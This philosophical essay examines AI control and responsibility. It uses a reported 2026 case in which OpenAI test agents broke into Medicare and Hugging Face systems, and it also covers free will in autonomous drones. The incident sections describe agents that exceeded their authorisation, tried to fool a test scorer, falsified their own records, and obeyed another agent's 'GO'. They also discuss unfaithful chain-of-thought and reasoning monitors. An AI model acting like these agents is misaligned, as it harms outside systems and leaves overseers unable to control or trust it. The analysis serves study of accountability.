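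By the definition of tracking, if the agent tracks the agenda, its behaviour should change when the agenda does. The principal could check this more directly by running a copy of the agent on last month's mail, once with the current agenda and once without the passage about students. If it declines the same meetings both times, the passage had no effect on those decisions. A mistake planted in the weekly record would show whether she reads it, just as a known civilian placed on a target list would show whether an operator checks the list.

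Honest inspection also depends on people who are willing to object. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people affected by an agent need recognised standing and the means to challenge what it does, and that software alone cannot provide these. A student may hesitate to demand an explanation from the professor who will examine his thesis and write his references. He would need someone else in the university to complain to, and that person would need access to the agent's record.

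## OpenAI's agents in outside computer systems, 2026: tracing an act nobody ordered

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered other organisations' computer systems, although nobody at the company had asked them to. By contrast, a professor whose agent turns away the wrong people did at least ask it to decline meetings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls such conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed". That description seems accurate, but it doesn't explain what the agents were acting on or who could have stopped them.

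### Medicare in June, Hugging Face in July

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first event from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

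OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed its agents' past activity, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the Australian agency's inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

The second event involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 7 July OpenAI began a large round of tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending the agents to work in isolation from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, mostly between 11 and 13 July.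 Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to discover the next day that its agents were involved, and the company announced this on 21 July.

### What were the agents responding to?

The agents in the July attack at first seemed to want the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass.

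Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove confidential information from their report. In August they concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

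Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to obtain a hidden code by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be done that way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to obtain the codes without doing the tasks. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that a scorer would check how they got each code and fail them for cheating. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the codes they already had.

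OpenAI confirms that the attack did not improve the agents' scores, though it lists the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. The two accounts overlap, since some agents did look for solutions, but the METR finding better explains why agents that already had the codes kept going for days.

The tracking condition can sort the possible reasons by whether changing each one would have changed the agents' behavior.

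The assigned task clearly influenced what the agents did. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before July OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If every task had been solvable, most of these agents would presumably have just done the work. In the Medicare case, the task explains why the agent went to a health database rather than a bank. It does not explain why the agent took private files, because a person who asks for research on medical spending has not asked the agent to break into anything.

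OpenAI trained the models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack, the agents searched more and more often for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour, which "may have contributed" to what happened later. As part of the agents' history, past rewards may help explain the attack in the way that a teenage decision to become a jerk explains how Vargas's Jeff treats his staff. But the agents' reasoning in July was also full of guesses about how the test would score them, so they were also pursuing a reward at the time.

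The wishes of OpenAI's staff seem to have mattered least. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they realised that it was out of scope and unethical. In one case that OpenAI quotes, an agent described the intrusion in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. A sterner instruction might have deterred some agents, but the staff's wishes were already clear enough for the agents to describe them correctly. The staff also had a more distal reason for running the test: they wanted to find out what the models could do and what safeguards they needed. Cheating makes the results useless for this, so on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale the agents served the most proximal aim, passing the test, at the expense of the more distal aim that the test was meant to serve.

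Some agents were also responding to each other. One stopped because it reasoned that it had no permission to harm outside systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of collaborating came from training that rewarded teamwork. An agent that obeys any message that looks like an order responds to instructions even from sources with no authority to give them.

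The agents behaved rather like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. They responded to a pass mark, and in July to a version of it that existed only in their interpretation of a paper. No human had a reason to want that version satisfied, so the attack does not seem to have tracked anyone's reasons.

### The agents that refused

Some agents declined to join the attack, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Others objected to particular tactics, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack participated in it.

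Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity requirement is met if there is some possible scenario in which the same mechanism reacts to a reason to do otherwise. With a person, one has to imagine that scenario, but OpenAI ran copies of the same model many times in similar conditions, and in some runs a copy refused. The mechanism therefore meets the requirement. This counts against the requirement more than it counts in favour of the agents, because nobody would trust a security guard who refused to help burglars one night in ten. A defender could reply that a run with different messages or a different task involves a different mechanism, but the theory gives no rule for deciding this. Whether an agent of this kind could itself be responsible depends on more than how often it refuses.

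### What logs and written reasoning can show

Most of the evidence about motive comes from the agents' chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it works out what to do next. The logs of their actions show which systems they entered and when, but not why they did so or what would have happened otherwise. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the record of a successful run may not establish whether another run would produce the same result.

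Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models the same questions with and without a hint at an answer, took the cases where the hint changed a model's answer, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

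Given these results, the absence of a stated motive in an agent's transcript is very weak evidence that the agent didn't have it. If 1,000 agents acted on a motive and a quarter of them wrote it down, an investigator who searched the transcripts would find 250 and miss the other 750. Wijk and colleagues reported that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own work. The true share may be higher, since other agents may have had the same interest without mentioning it.

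An explicit statement is better evidence. When an agent writes out a plan to deceive a scorer and then tries it, the simplest explanation is that the plan guided the act. The agents were much more candid in the July transcripts than the 2025 experiments suggested they would be. One likely reason is that a model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing about it, whereas an agent that works for days on a complicated plan has to write much of it down. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads this reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved the system with the benefit of hindsight before making this claim, so the older version might have done less well.

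The July records also have weaknesses. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and easy to spot. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. Their finding that the agents were trying to fool a scorer does not depend on a favourable reading, because that motive is unflattering.

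Rerunning the agents with one condition changed would test the finding more directly than reading transcripts. If agents in a sealed copy of the test learned that nobody checks how they get the codes, and then handed them in, this would strongly support the METR account. In a related comparison, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product. But that setup changes many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which reason made the difference.

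The origin of the agents' dispositions is less certain than their aim in July. The Decoder reported that, before the investigation, METR had called for independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs produce such misbehaviour. But the agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question, so the only explanation of the training is OpenAI's own cautious account.

### Who could have understood the agents?

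The tracing condition requires one person with both technical and moral understanding, and OpenAI had several candidates.

The evaluators ran the tests to find out what the models could do, so they could not have fully known this beforehand. But they knew they were uncertain, which was a reason to contain the models more carefully. OpenAI instead ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It had invested heavily in monitoring its models' reasoning but did not use that monitoring in these evaluations.

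The people who trained and studied the models were better placed to foresee the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. For at least a decade, models had also been finding unintended ways to earn rewards. By Fischer and Tognazzini's standard, it was enough to foresee that agents with impossible tasks and no acceptable way to give up would look for forbidden ways to pass, even if nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular. That description is specific enough to act on, as OpenAI is now doing by rewarding models that report a broken task or stop safely.

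The managers had the power to stop the tests and briefly used it. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. Security staff investigated, rebuilt the service and closed one of the routes the agents had used, and OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. By the company's account, the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or see what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The Patriot developers who knew about the misclassifications were similarly cut off from the crews who fired, but OpenAI's two groups worked for the same company, and a short report from one to the other might have been enough.

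Several people at OpenAI may be to blame under the separate standards suggested for Patriot, because they probably could and should have understood the danger. But neither OpenAI nor the METR investigators have publicly identified anyone who actually understood it between 8 and 13 July and could have stopped the tests, so there is no evidence that anyone had control at the time.

Baum and colleagues divide the failures of AI agents into failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and where to look for responsibility depends on the kind of failure. The Hugging Face attack involved at least three of these kinds. The tasks left agents no acceptable way to stop, the agents broke limits they could describe, and what one team saw in May did not reach the people who needed it. Different teams were involved in each failure, so no single employee could answer for the whole attack,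 although the company could.

### Who expected to answer to outsiders?

OpenAI's staff surely knew that they would have to account for their work to someone, but they seem to have been mistaken about whom. SiliconANGLE, writing about agents that had edited an outside wiki in May and June, quotes the company's explanation that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment is the industry's word for AI systems doing things that their makers or users did not intend. Someone who thinks of it as a research topic expects to answer to the readers of technical papers. She may fully understand what the agents can do and never consider that she must also answer to the owner of a wiki or a Medicare portal.

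OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made much the same admission to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that he apologised in his opening statement for models that had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Committee members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he answered that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

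OpenAI had some reason to wait for facts, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But it had documented the breach at least 29 days before it wrote to the agency, and all that time the portal had a weakness that its operators did not know about. Kwon agreed that they might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told them. On Kiener's account of strict moral answerability, the duty to answer does not depend on anyone having established fault, so a company that has only some of the facts must still share them. Kwon likewise told the committee that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He said that OpenAI had recently told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours.

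An apology in October can't satisfy the tracing condition for an act in June. Kwon spoke for the company, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. There is no sign that either man knew what the agent was doing when it entered the portal. At the hearing, OpenAI did accept that it must answer for what its agents do, even when nobody told them to do it.

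### Two rules against blaming the machine

OpenAI did not argue in Sydney that the agent, and not the company, committed the breach. In California it could not use that defence in a civil suit. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously.

A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument two years earlier, in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares, and it told him that passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It told British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, that it was not liable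 for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

Under both rules, a company cannot disown what its machine does because nobody there ordered it, but neither rule imposes strict liability. Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. AB 316 lets defendants argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not use the defence that the agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. The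 court would then look at what the internal team saw in May and whom it told. There is no sign of such a lawsuit, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Strict attribution determines who is responsible to the victim. Hugging Face would not have to show why the agents attacked it, a question that took three investigators six days and a great deal of computing to answer approximately. Without strict attribution, a company would have an incentive to make its systems more autonomous, because doing so could reduce its liability.

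AB 316 does not settle whether anybody was in control. If one company watches its agent enter a hospital's records and lets it carry on, and another finds out two months later that its agent did the same, both have to answer to the hospital. A court would probably treat the first more harshly, but each act counts as the company's own, even though only the first company had control of it. AB 316 also leaves open how to divide responsibility between a company that builds a model and another that uses it, which is easy to overlook when OpenAI does both. Jarmak advises organisations to assign responsibility only where control exists, whereas strict attribution makes the company answer first and leaves it to acquire control afterwards.

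Whether the company does so depends partly on what it would lose by not doing so. Air Canada could fix its chatbot or take it down, but it could also have done neither and absorbed a loss of a few hundred dollars. In the Medicare case there was little damage to sue over. Without OpenAI's email, no one might have known to sue, and attributing the act to the company would then have been of little use to the victim.

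On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, it will require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and will set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

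An offence of failing to prevent harm comes closer to the idea of control than either AB 316 or the decision in Moffatt. The best-known example is in Britain's Bribery Act 2010, under which a company commits an offence if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. An Australian court applying a similar rule to AI agents would have to decide whether a company's procedures were adequate by asking whether it monitored its agents, whether the people who saw warning signs could reach those with the power to stop a test, and whether an agent with an impossible task had a permitted way to give up.

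## An imagined drone with free will: agent-causal accounts of control

California's rule against blaming the machine does not settle whether an AI system could ever deserve blame. In 2025 Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued that some AI systems have a kind of free will. His two examples are Voyager, a program built on a language model that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he thinks moral responsibility may move from the developers of such systems to the systems themselves.

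Suppose a commander sends the drone Spitenik to kill a bomb-maker, and three hours later it kills his brother by mistake. If the drone acted of its own free will, she might say that the killing was its act, not hers. Whether she has a point depends on what free will is. Martela uses the term for something that events inside a machine can provide, while agent-causal theorists use it for a power that belongs to the agent itself. It is doubtful that any existing machine has that power.

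### Free will as the best explanation

Martela takes his conditions from Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a person, animal or machine has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
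- Causal control: those states are the "difference-making causes" of what it does.

An intention makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. If I is the drone's intention to fire and F is its firing, the conditions are ¬I □→ ¬F and I □→ F. Himmelreich's conditions for a commander's control have the same form, with the commander's order in place of the intention.

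Alternative possibilities look harder for a machine, because software normally allows only one next step. List answers that we can describe the same system in more or less detail. Suppose Spitenik fires when it estimates a probability of at least 0.9 that a man is its target, and people who explain its behaviour say only that it was "fairly sure". That description fits estimates of both 0.89 and 0.91, but the drone holds fire at 0.89 and shoots at 0.91. Its exact state allows only one outcome, while the description people use to explain its choices allows both. List holds that free will, in people as much as in machines, depends on what is possible at this less detailed level.

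List attributes free will only where explaining a system as an agent is clearly better than the alternatives. A chess computer seems to choose when it picks the move its program scores highest, but describing it as a device that turns each position into the next explains it just as well, so there is no need to suppose that it chooses. List's military example is a drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats nobody defined in advance. He sets out criteria for free will but does not claim that any current system meets them.

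Martela holds that the only workable way to explain Voyager and Spitenik is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List thinks this distinction is misleading because it makes functional free will sound inferior.

Spitenik is a weak example by List's own test. Martela gives it only the cognitive abilities of today's drones, and an engineer can often explain why one of those fired by pointing to a threshold in its software. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that deciding whether a system is an agent requires looking at how it is built as well as how it behaves. Two drones might behave alike even though one weighs its options and the other looks up every answer in an enormous table. List can partly accept this,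 since he treats a good explanation as evidence of a capacity, not its definition.

Neither account is agent-causal. On both, the drone's states, such as its beliefs, goals and intentions, cause its conduct, and Martela denies that functional free will amounts to anything more.

### The agent as a cause

Roderick Chisholm brought agent causation back into the debate in 1964 with his lecture *Human Freedom and the Self*. He imagined a man who shoots someone. If a second man had forced the first man's finger onto the trigger, the first could not have prevented the shot. Chisholm thought the same was true if the man's own beliefs and desires caused the shot, unless he was responsible for having them. He compared a man whose desires produce his acts to a badly built dam, which has to give way in a flood. The man would not be responsible if nothing caused the shot either, because then it would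 just have happened to him.

Chisholm concluded that the man himself must cause something, probably an event in his brain, without anything causing him to do so. He called an agent's causing an event immanent causation, and one event's causing another transeunt causation. He admitted that his view required "somewhat far-reaching assumptions about the self". Martinez (2024) quotes this remark in *Rethinking Agent Causation*, a dissertation defending the view, to explain why so many philosophers distrust it.

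Timothy O'Connor, in *Persons and Causes* (2000), tried to make the assumptions more modest. On his view, a person directly causes the forming of an intention. Her power to do this emerges from the way her body and brain are organised, so it doesn't require a soul, but it isn't reducible to the powers of her parts. Her reasons make some choices more likely without producing any of them.

Randolph Clarke gave reasons a larger part. In a 1993 paper he proposed that the agent and her reasons together cause a free decision. If a soldier spares a prisoner out of pity, her pity helps cause the decision but leaves open that she might have decided otherwise. She is also a cause, and this makes the decision up to her. Clarke's version seems the easiest to believe, and his 2003 book developed it in more detail than anyone had before. But he concluded there that, on balance, the arguments count against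 the possibility of agent causation.

Steward (2012) argues in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* that it is a mistake to say that agents cause their actions. If they did, one could ask how an agent caused her action, and if the answer is "by acting", the same question arises about that act, and so on without end. Steward instead takes an action to be the agent's causing of something else, in the first instance a movement of her body.

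On this account, agents have a two-way power to do something or not do it at that moment. Until the agent acts, nothing has settled what she will do, not even her reasons or a firm intention. In 1943 Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator in occupied Paris, declined London's offer to get her out after the Germans had broken up her network, and she died as a result. Steward could allow that loyalty explains the refusal while holding that it had not settled the matter until Khan refused. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, which opens with this case, rejects the choice between treating such a decision as an "uncaused spark" and reducing it to mechanism.

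Steward thinks animals have this power too. A bored cat may be unable to stop itself from stalking a mouse, but it can go round by one side or the other, pause, or crouch here instead of there. An agent therefore needs only to have been able not to make the particular movements she made, even if she could not have avoided doing that kind of thing. Steward concludes that agency itself is incompatible with determinism. Determinism would then also rule out moral responsibility, and this argument does not rely on claims about whether blame would be fair.

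### Does the person disappear without it?

In the usual philosophical account of action, a person acts when her beliefs and desires cause an intention, and the intention causes her body to move in the right way. David Velleman objected in 1992 that nobody does anything in this account, because the person is only the place where these events occur.

The trouble is with the words "in the right way". In a well-known example of Donald Davidson's, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and realises that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but loosening his grip was not something he did. According to Steward, nobody has explained "the right way" without either allowing counterexamples or assuming that the agent was the source of the movement,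 which is what the account was supposed to explain.

Defenders of the usual account have a good reply to Velleman. Water did not disappear when chemists found out that it is H₂O, and a person does not disappear if her acting consists in her own beliefs and intentions causing her behavior. Velleman himself wanted a better account of those states, one that included a desire to act in accordance with reasons, and saw no need for agent causation.

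Derk Pereboom's version of the complaint is harder to answer, but it counts only against libertarians who rely on events alone. Suppose determinism is false, events are the only causes, and a soldier's reasons for and against shooting are evenly balanced. Her decision can then go either way even when everything that bears on it is in place. Nothing settles which decision occurs, and she does not seem to settle it either. A compatibilist can accept that earlier events settle her decision and still say that she controls it, so long as those events include her responding to her reasons.

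The reply about water also has a drawback. If a person acts when her states cause her behavior, it is difficult to deny that Spitenik acts in the same way, provided it really has such states. Those who believe that only events are causes would need some other reason to deny the drone's responsibility, such as its inability to recognize moral reasons.

### Luck, timing, reasons and physics

Peter van Inwagen imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie. She tells the truth, and God then returns the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in before she decided. Since her decision is undetermined, she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. If she lies in about half of them, then her decision in any given replay looks like a matter of chance. Van Inwagen thought that adding agent causation would not help, because it would also be a matter of chance which decision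 Alice caused.

Agent-causal theorists answer that something a person controls should not be called chance. In each replay, Alice determines what happens, and nothing makes her do it. This seems a fair answer to the charge that her decision merely happens to her. But it doesn't explain why she lies in some replays and not in others, since nothing about her before the decision differs between them.

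C. D. Broad raised the problem of timing in the 1930s. Events occur at particular times, so they can explain why their effects occur when they do. Alice has existed for decades, so if she is the cause, it is unclear why the effect occurs now rather than an hour ago. Clarke's version has the easiest reply, since the agent and her reasons cause the action together, and she comes to have those reasons at a particular time. O'Connor can say something similar about when the power becomes available. On Steward's account there is less to explain, because the action is the agent's settling of the matter and happens when she acts.

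If reasons do not produce the decision, it may also seem that they cannot explain it. O'Connor answers that a person can act for a reason if she already had the relevant desire when she decided and meant her act to satisfy it. This is hard to apply to a soldier who hates a man and has orders to shoot him, but shoots him only because of the orders. Clarke can say that the orders caused the decision and the hatred did not. Martinez argues for treating acting on a reason as a basic relation that cannot be analysed further. That avoids counterexamples, but it gives up explaining which of several possible motives an act came from, the thing investigators of the OpenAI agents most wanted to find out.

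Pereboom calls his main empirical argument the wild coincidence objection. Suppose physics gives the brain events behind some kind of decision a 32 percent chance of occurring. If people cause these events freely, it would be a wild coincidence if they caused them about 32 percent of the time over thousands of decisions. One reply is that we should expect departures from the predicted rate, but nobody has found any. Martinez replies that the objection overstates what the evidence shows about the laws of nature. A third reply, which fits O'Connor's view, is that there is no coincidence if the conditions that give the events their probability also shape the agent's power. This reply is the most promising of the three, though it makes the power very hard to detect.

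### Could software have such a power?

Engineers can replay a drone's decision, which nobody can do with Alice's. The drone's software normally generates random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed. Given the same seed, inputs and order of operations, Spitenik does the same thing every time. Parallel chips sometimes finish their sums in a different order and give slightly different results, but engineers can trace those differences to the hardware.

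On Chisholm's view, Spitenik would have to start something that nothing else caused it to start, and a replay would give no evidence that it had. Connecting the software to a source of physical noise could make otherwise identical runs diverge, but the noise would then determine whether the man died. The drone would control this no more than a person controls how a coin she tosses lands.

O'Connor's theory leaves a little more room for a drone with free will, because he thinks a new power can emerge from matter organised in the right way, and it would be arbitrary to insist on living tissue. But digital chips are unlikely to have such a power, because manufacturers build them so that only the logical state of the circuits affects the output. If a new power changed a result, an error-correcting circuit would reverse the change as a fault.

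On Clarke's view, it may be impossible to tell by observation whether a drone is itself a cause of its firing. Suppose two drones fire with the same probability in the same circumstances, but only one is such a cause. Their records would look alike. This is less of a problem for people, since each of us has at least the impression of deciding, and we can reasonably assume others are like us.

Steward starts by distinguishing things that have bodies from things that do not. A cat has a body, but she says no clock, computer or mobile phone does. A drone has wings and cameras, and a pilot might say it "wants" to turn left, but Steward thinks people apply such ideas to inanimate things only partially or as a metaphor. In her view, people ordinarily think inanimate things must do exactly what their circumstances make them do. Her evidence is mostly about how people classify things, beginning in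 infancy. She accepts that this way of thinking might turn out to be confused, but thinks it sensible to start by assuming that it picks out a real difference.

Martinez argues that agent causation need not require a basic kind of cause other than events, and that it is compatible with some theories on which events are the causes. If he is right, the difference between a soldier and a drone might lie in how the events are organised. The question about software would then be much closer to List's, although Martinez is defending a theory of human freedom and List is discussing machines.

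### Could a machine have guidance control of its own?

A machine is more likely to meet the conditions for control in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. List notes that Kendy Hess has argued that corporations act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own, and the question is whether a machine could do the same.

Responsiveness to reasons is the easier condition to meet. A drone would have to recognise an understandable pattern of reasons, some of them moral, such as a white flag, a child in the doorway or doubt about who the target is. It would also have to react to reasons, which means holding fire for a sufficient reason in at least one possible scenario. Engineers could in principle build such a drone, and the OpenAI agents that refused to join the attack arguably met the second requirement.

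Ownership is a harder condition for a machine to meet, because the machine would need well-founded beliefs that it is the source of its behaviour and a fair target of blame. A language model can produce sentences expressing these beliefs, but its training would have led it to produce them whether or not they were true. If Sparrow is right that nobody can punish a machine, the machine's belief that it is a fair target may also be false. But if Fischer drops the part about blame, as he was prepared to do in reply to Mele, a drone needs only a well-founded view of itself as having effects in the world, which is a modest requirement for a system that plans.

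Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires could not be morally responsible, because engineers would have given it its values, much as a manipulator might. Fischer would not accept this in general, since he makes an exception for designers who leave a person alone after the start of life, but developers do not leave their systems alone. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela compares AI to someone approaching adulthood and says that developers pass on their own moral convictions. Parents do this too, but developers, unlike parents, can replace those convictions overnight with an update.

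By Fischer's standard, a drone that nobody had altered for years would be a better candidate for owning its mechanism than one updated every week. This is awkward for armies, because the testing and correction that keep a weapon under human control would also prevent it from owning its mechanism.

### If the launch was the last act anyone authored

Agent-causal theorists have written about free will in general, and no one seems to have worked out in detail what their theories imply about weapons. The implications therefore have to be inferred, and some of the theorists might dispute them.

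Suppose Spitenik lacks the power. The commander's launch was then the last thing anyone did before the brother died, and what followed was a series of events, as when someone fires a shell. This does not excuse her. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), observed that people usually stop tracing harm back to an earlier actor when they reach another person's free, deliberate and informed act. If the drone is not an agent, no such act comes between the launch and the death, so the commander cannot plead that somebody else made the choice, though she can still plead that she could not have foreseen the mistake.

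It may still seem wrong that nobody decided to kill this man. One could use agent causation to argue for Asaro's demand that a person judge each attack:

1. It is wrong to kill someone in an attack unless an agent decided to kill that person.
2. Only something with a two-way power can decide anything.
3. The drone has no such power.
4. So it is wrong to let the drone kill anyone unless a person has decided to kill him.

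Agent causation supports the second and third steps, but the argument depends mostly on the first, which no theory of free will implies. Artillery crews kill people they never see, often without having chosen any of them individually, and the laws of war permit this within limits. Anyone who wants to forbid autonomous weapons on this ground needs to explain why the first step applies to a drone and not to a shell. Sparrow's point about respect for the dead might provide a reason, but it would also count against much artillery fire.

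The conclusion also does not require a decision close to the attack. If the commander names the bomb-maker and the drone kills him three hours later, a person did decide to kill him, so the argument gives no reason to object to the delay. The argument is stronger in the brother's case. A pilot who mistook the brother for the bomb-maker would still have decided to kill the man in front of her, but the commander decided only that a drone should look for someone who matched a description, and no one made any decision about the brother.

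On Steward's view, an agent has the two-way power to act or refrain only at particular times, and once the drone is beyond recall the commander can no longer settle whether it attacks. If she can watch the drone and call it back, she can be responsible for letting it continue, although Steward would not count her omission as an action. Agent causation therefore supports keeping a working means of recall more strongly than requiring a fresh approval before every shot. The commander must still know something that would give her a reason to recall the drone.

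### If the drone acts for itself

Suppose that Spitenik does have the power. The killing was then its own act, and the commander's relation to Spitenik resembles an officer's relation to a soldier who shot the wrong man. She could share the blame if she should have foreseen the killing, like the officer who put known murderers in charge of a prison camp. This is a reason to doubt that responsibility simply moves from the people to the machine, as Martela suggests it may.

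A being can act for itself without being responsible for anything. List holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought, and he thinks great apes plausibly have free will but lack that capacity. Steward likewise denies that animals are responsible for what they settle. A drone with free will might be like a guard dog that bites someone. The bite is in some sense the dog's own act, but people would blame only the handler, who knew that dogs can act on their own. Martela also says that free will is not enough for responsibility, so even if Spitenik has it, the commander may be the only person to blame.

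An army would have little reason to want such a weapon. If no order, however clear, settles what the drone will do, its commander can never be certain whether it will attack or hold fire. Himmelreich's requirement that the outcome follow the order in all relevantly similar situations would fail for the drone, as it would for any human subordinate who is free in this sense. Armies accept this in soldiers because a soldier who can disobey can also refuse an unlawful order. Someone might want a drone that can refuse for the same reason, but a drone that reliably recognised and refused unlawful orders would provide this advantage without any mysterious power.

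### Does delegation remove responsibility?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory partly because they think libertarians might have to say that delegating a decision to a machine removes responsibility. Libertarians, as they describe them, base responsibility on a special power that only humans have.

A libertarian can hold that the commander exercised her agent-causal power when she launched the drone, and that she is responsible for the results she could foresee. Libertarians usually treat the drunk driver this way, though he may have no free choice left when he hits someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves quote Vargas's remark that nearly all parties to the free will debate appeal to tracing, which bases responsibility for an outcome on an earlier free choice. Concluding that nobody is responsible because the machine has no free will therefore requires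 a claim that few libertarians would accept, that people are responsible only for what they freely do at that moment.

Their description also fits some libertarians better than others. Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers and regards her view as naturalistic. O'Connor ties the power to the organisation of the body. Neither believes that people entirely escape the influence of biology and upbringing.

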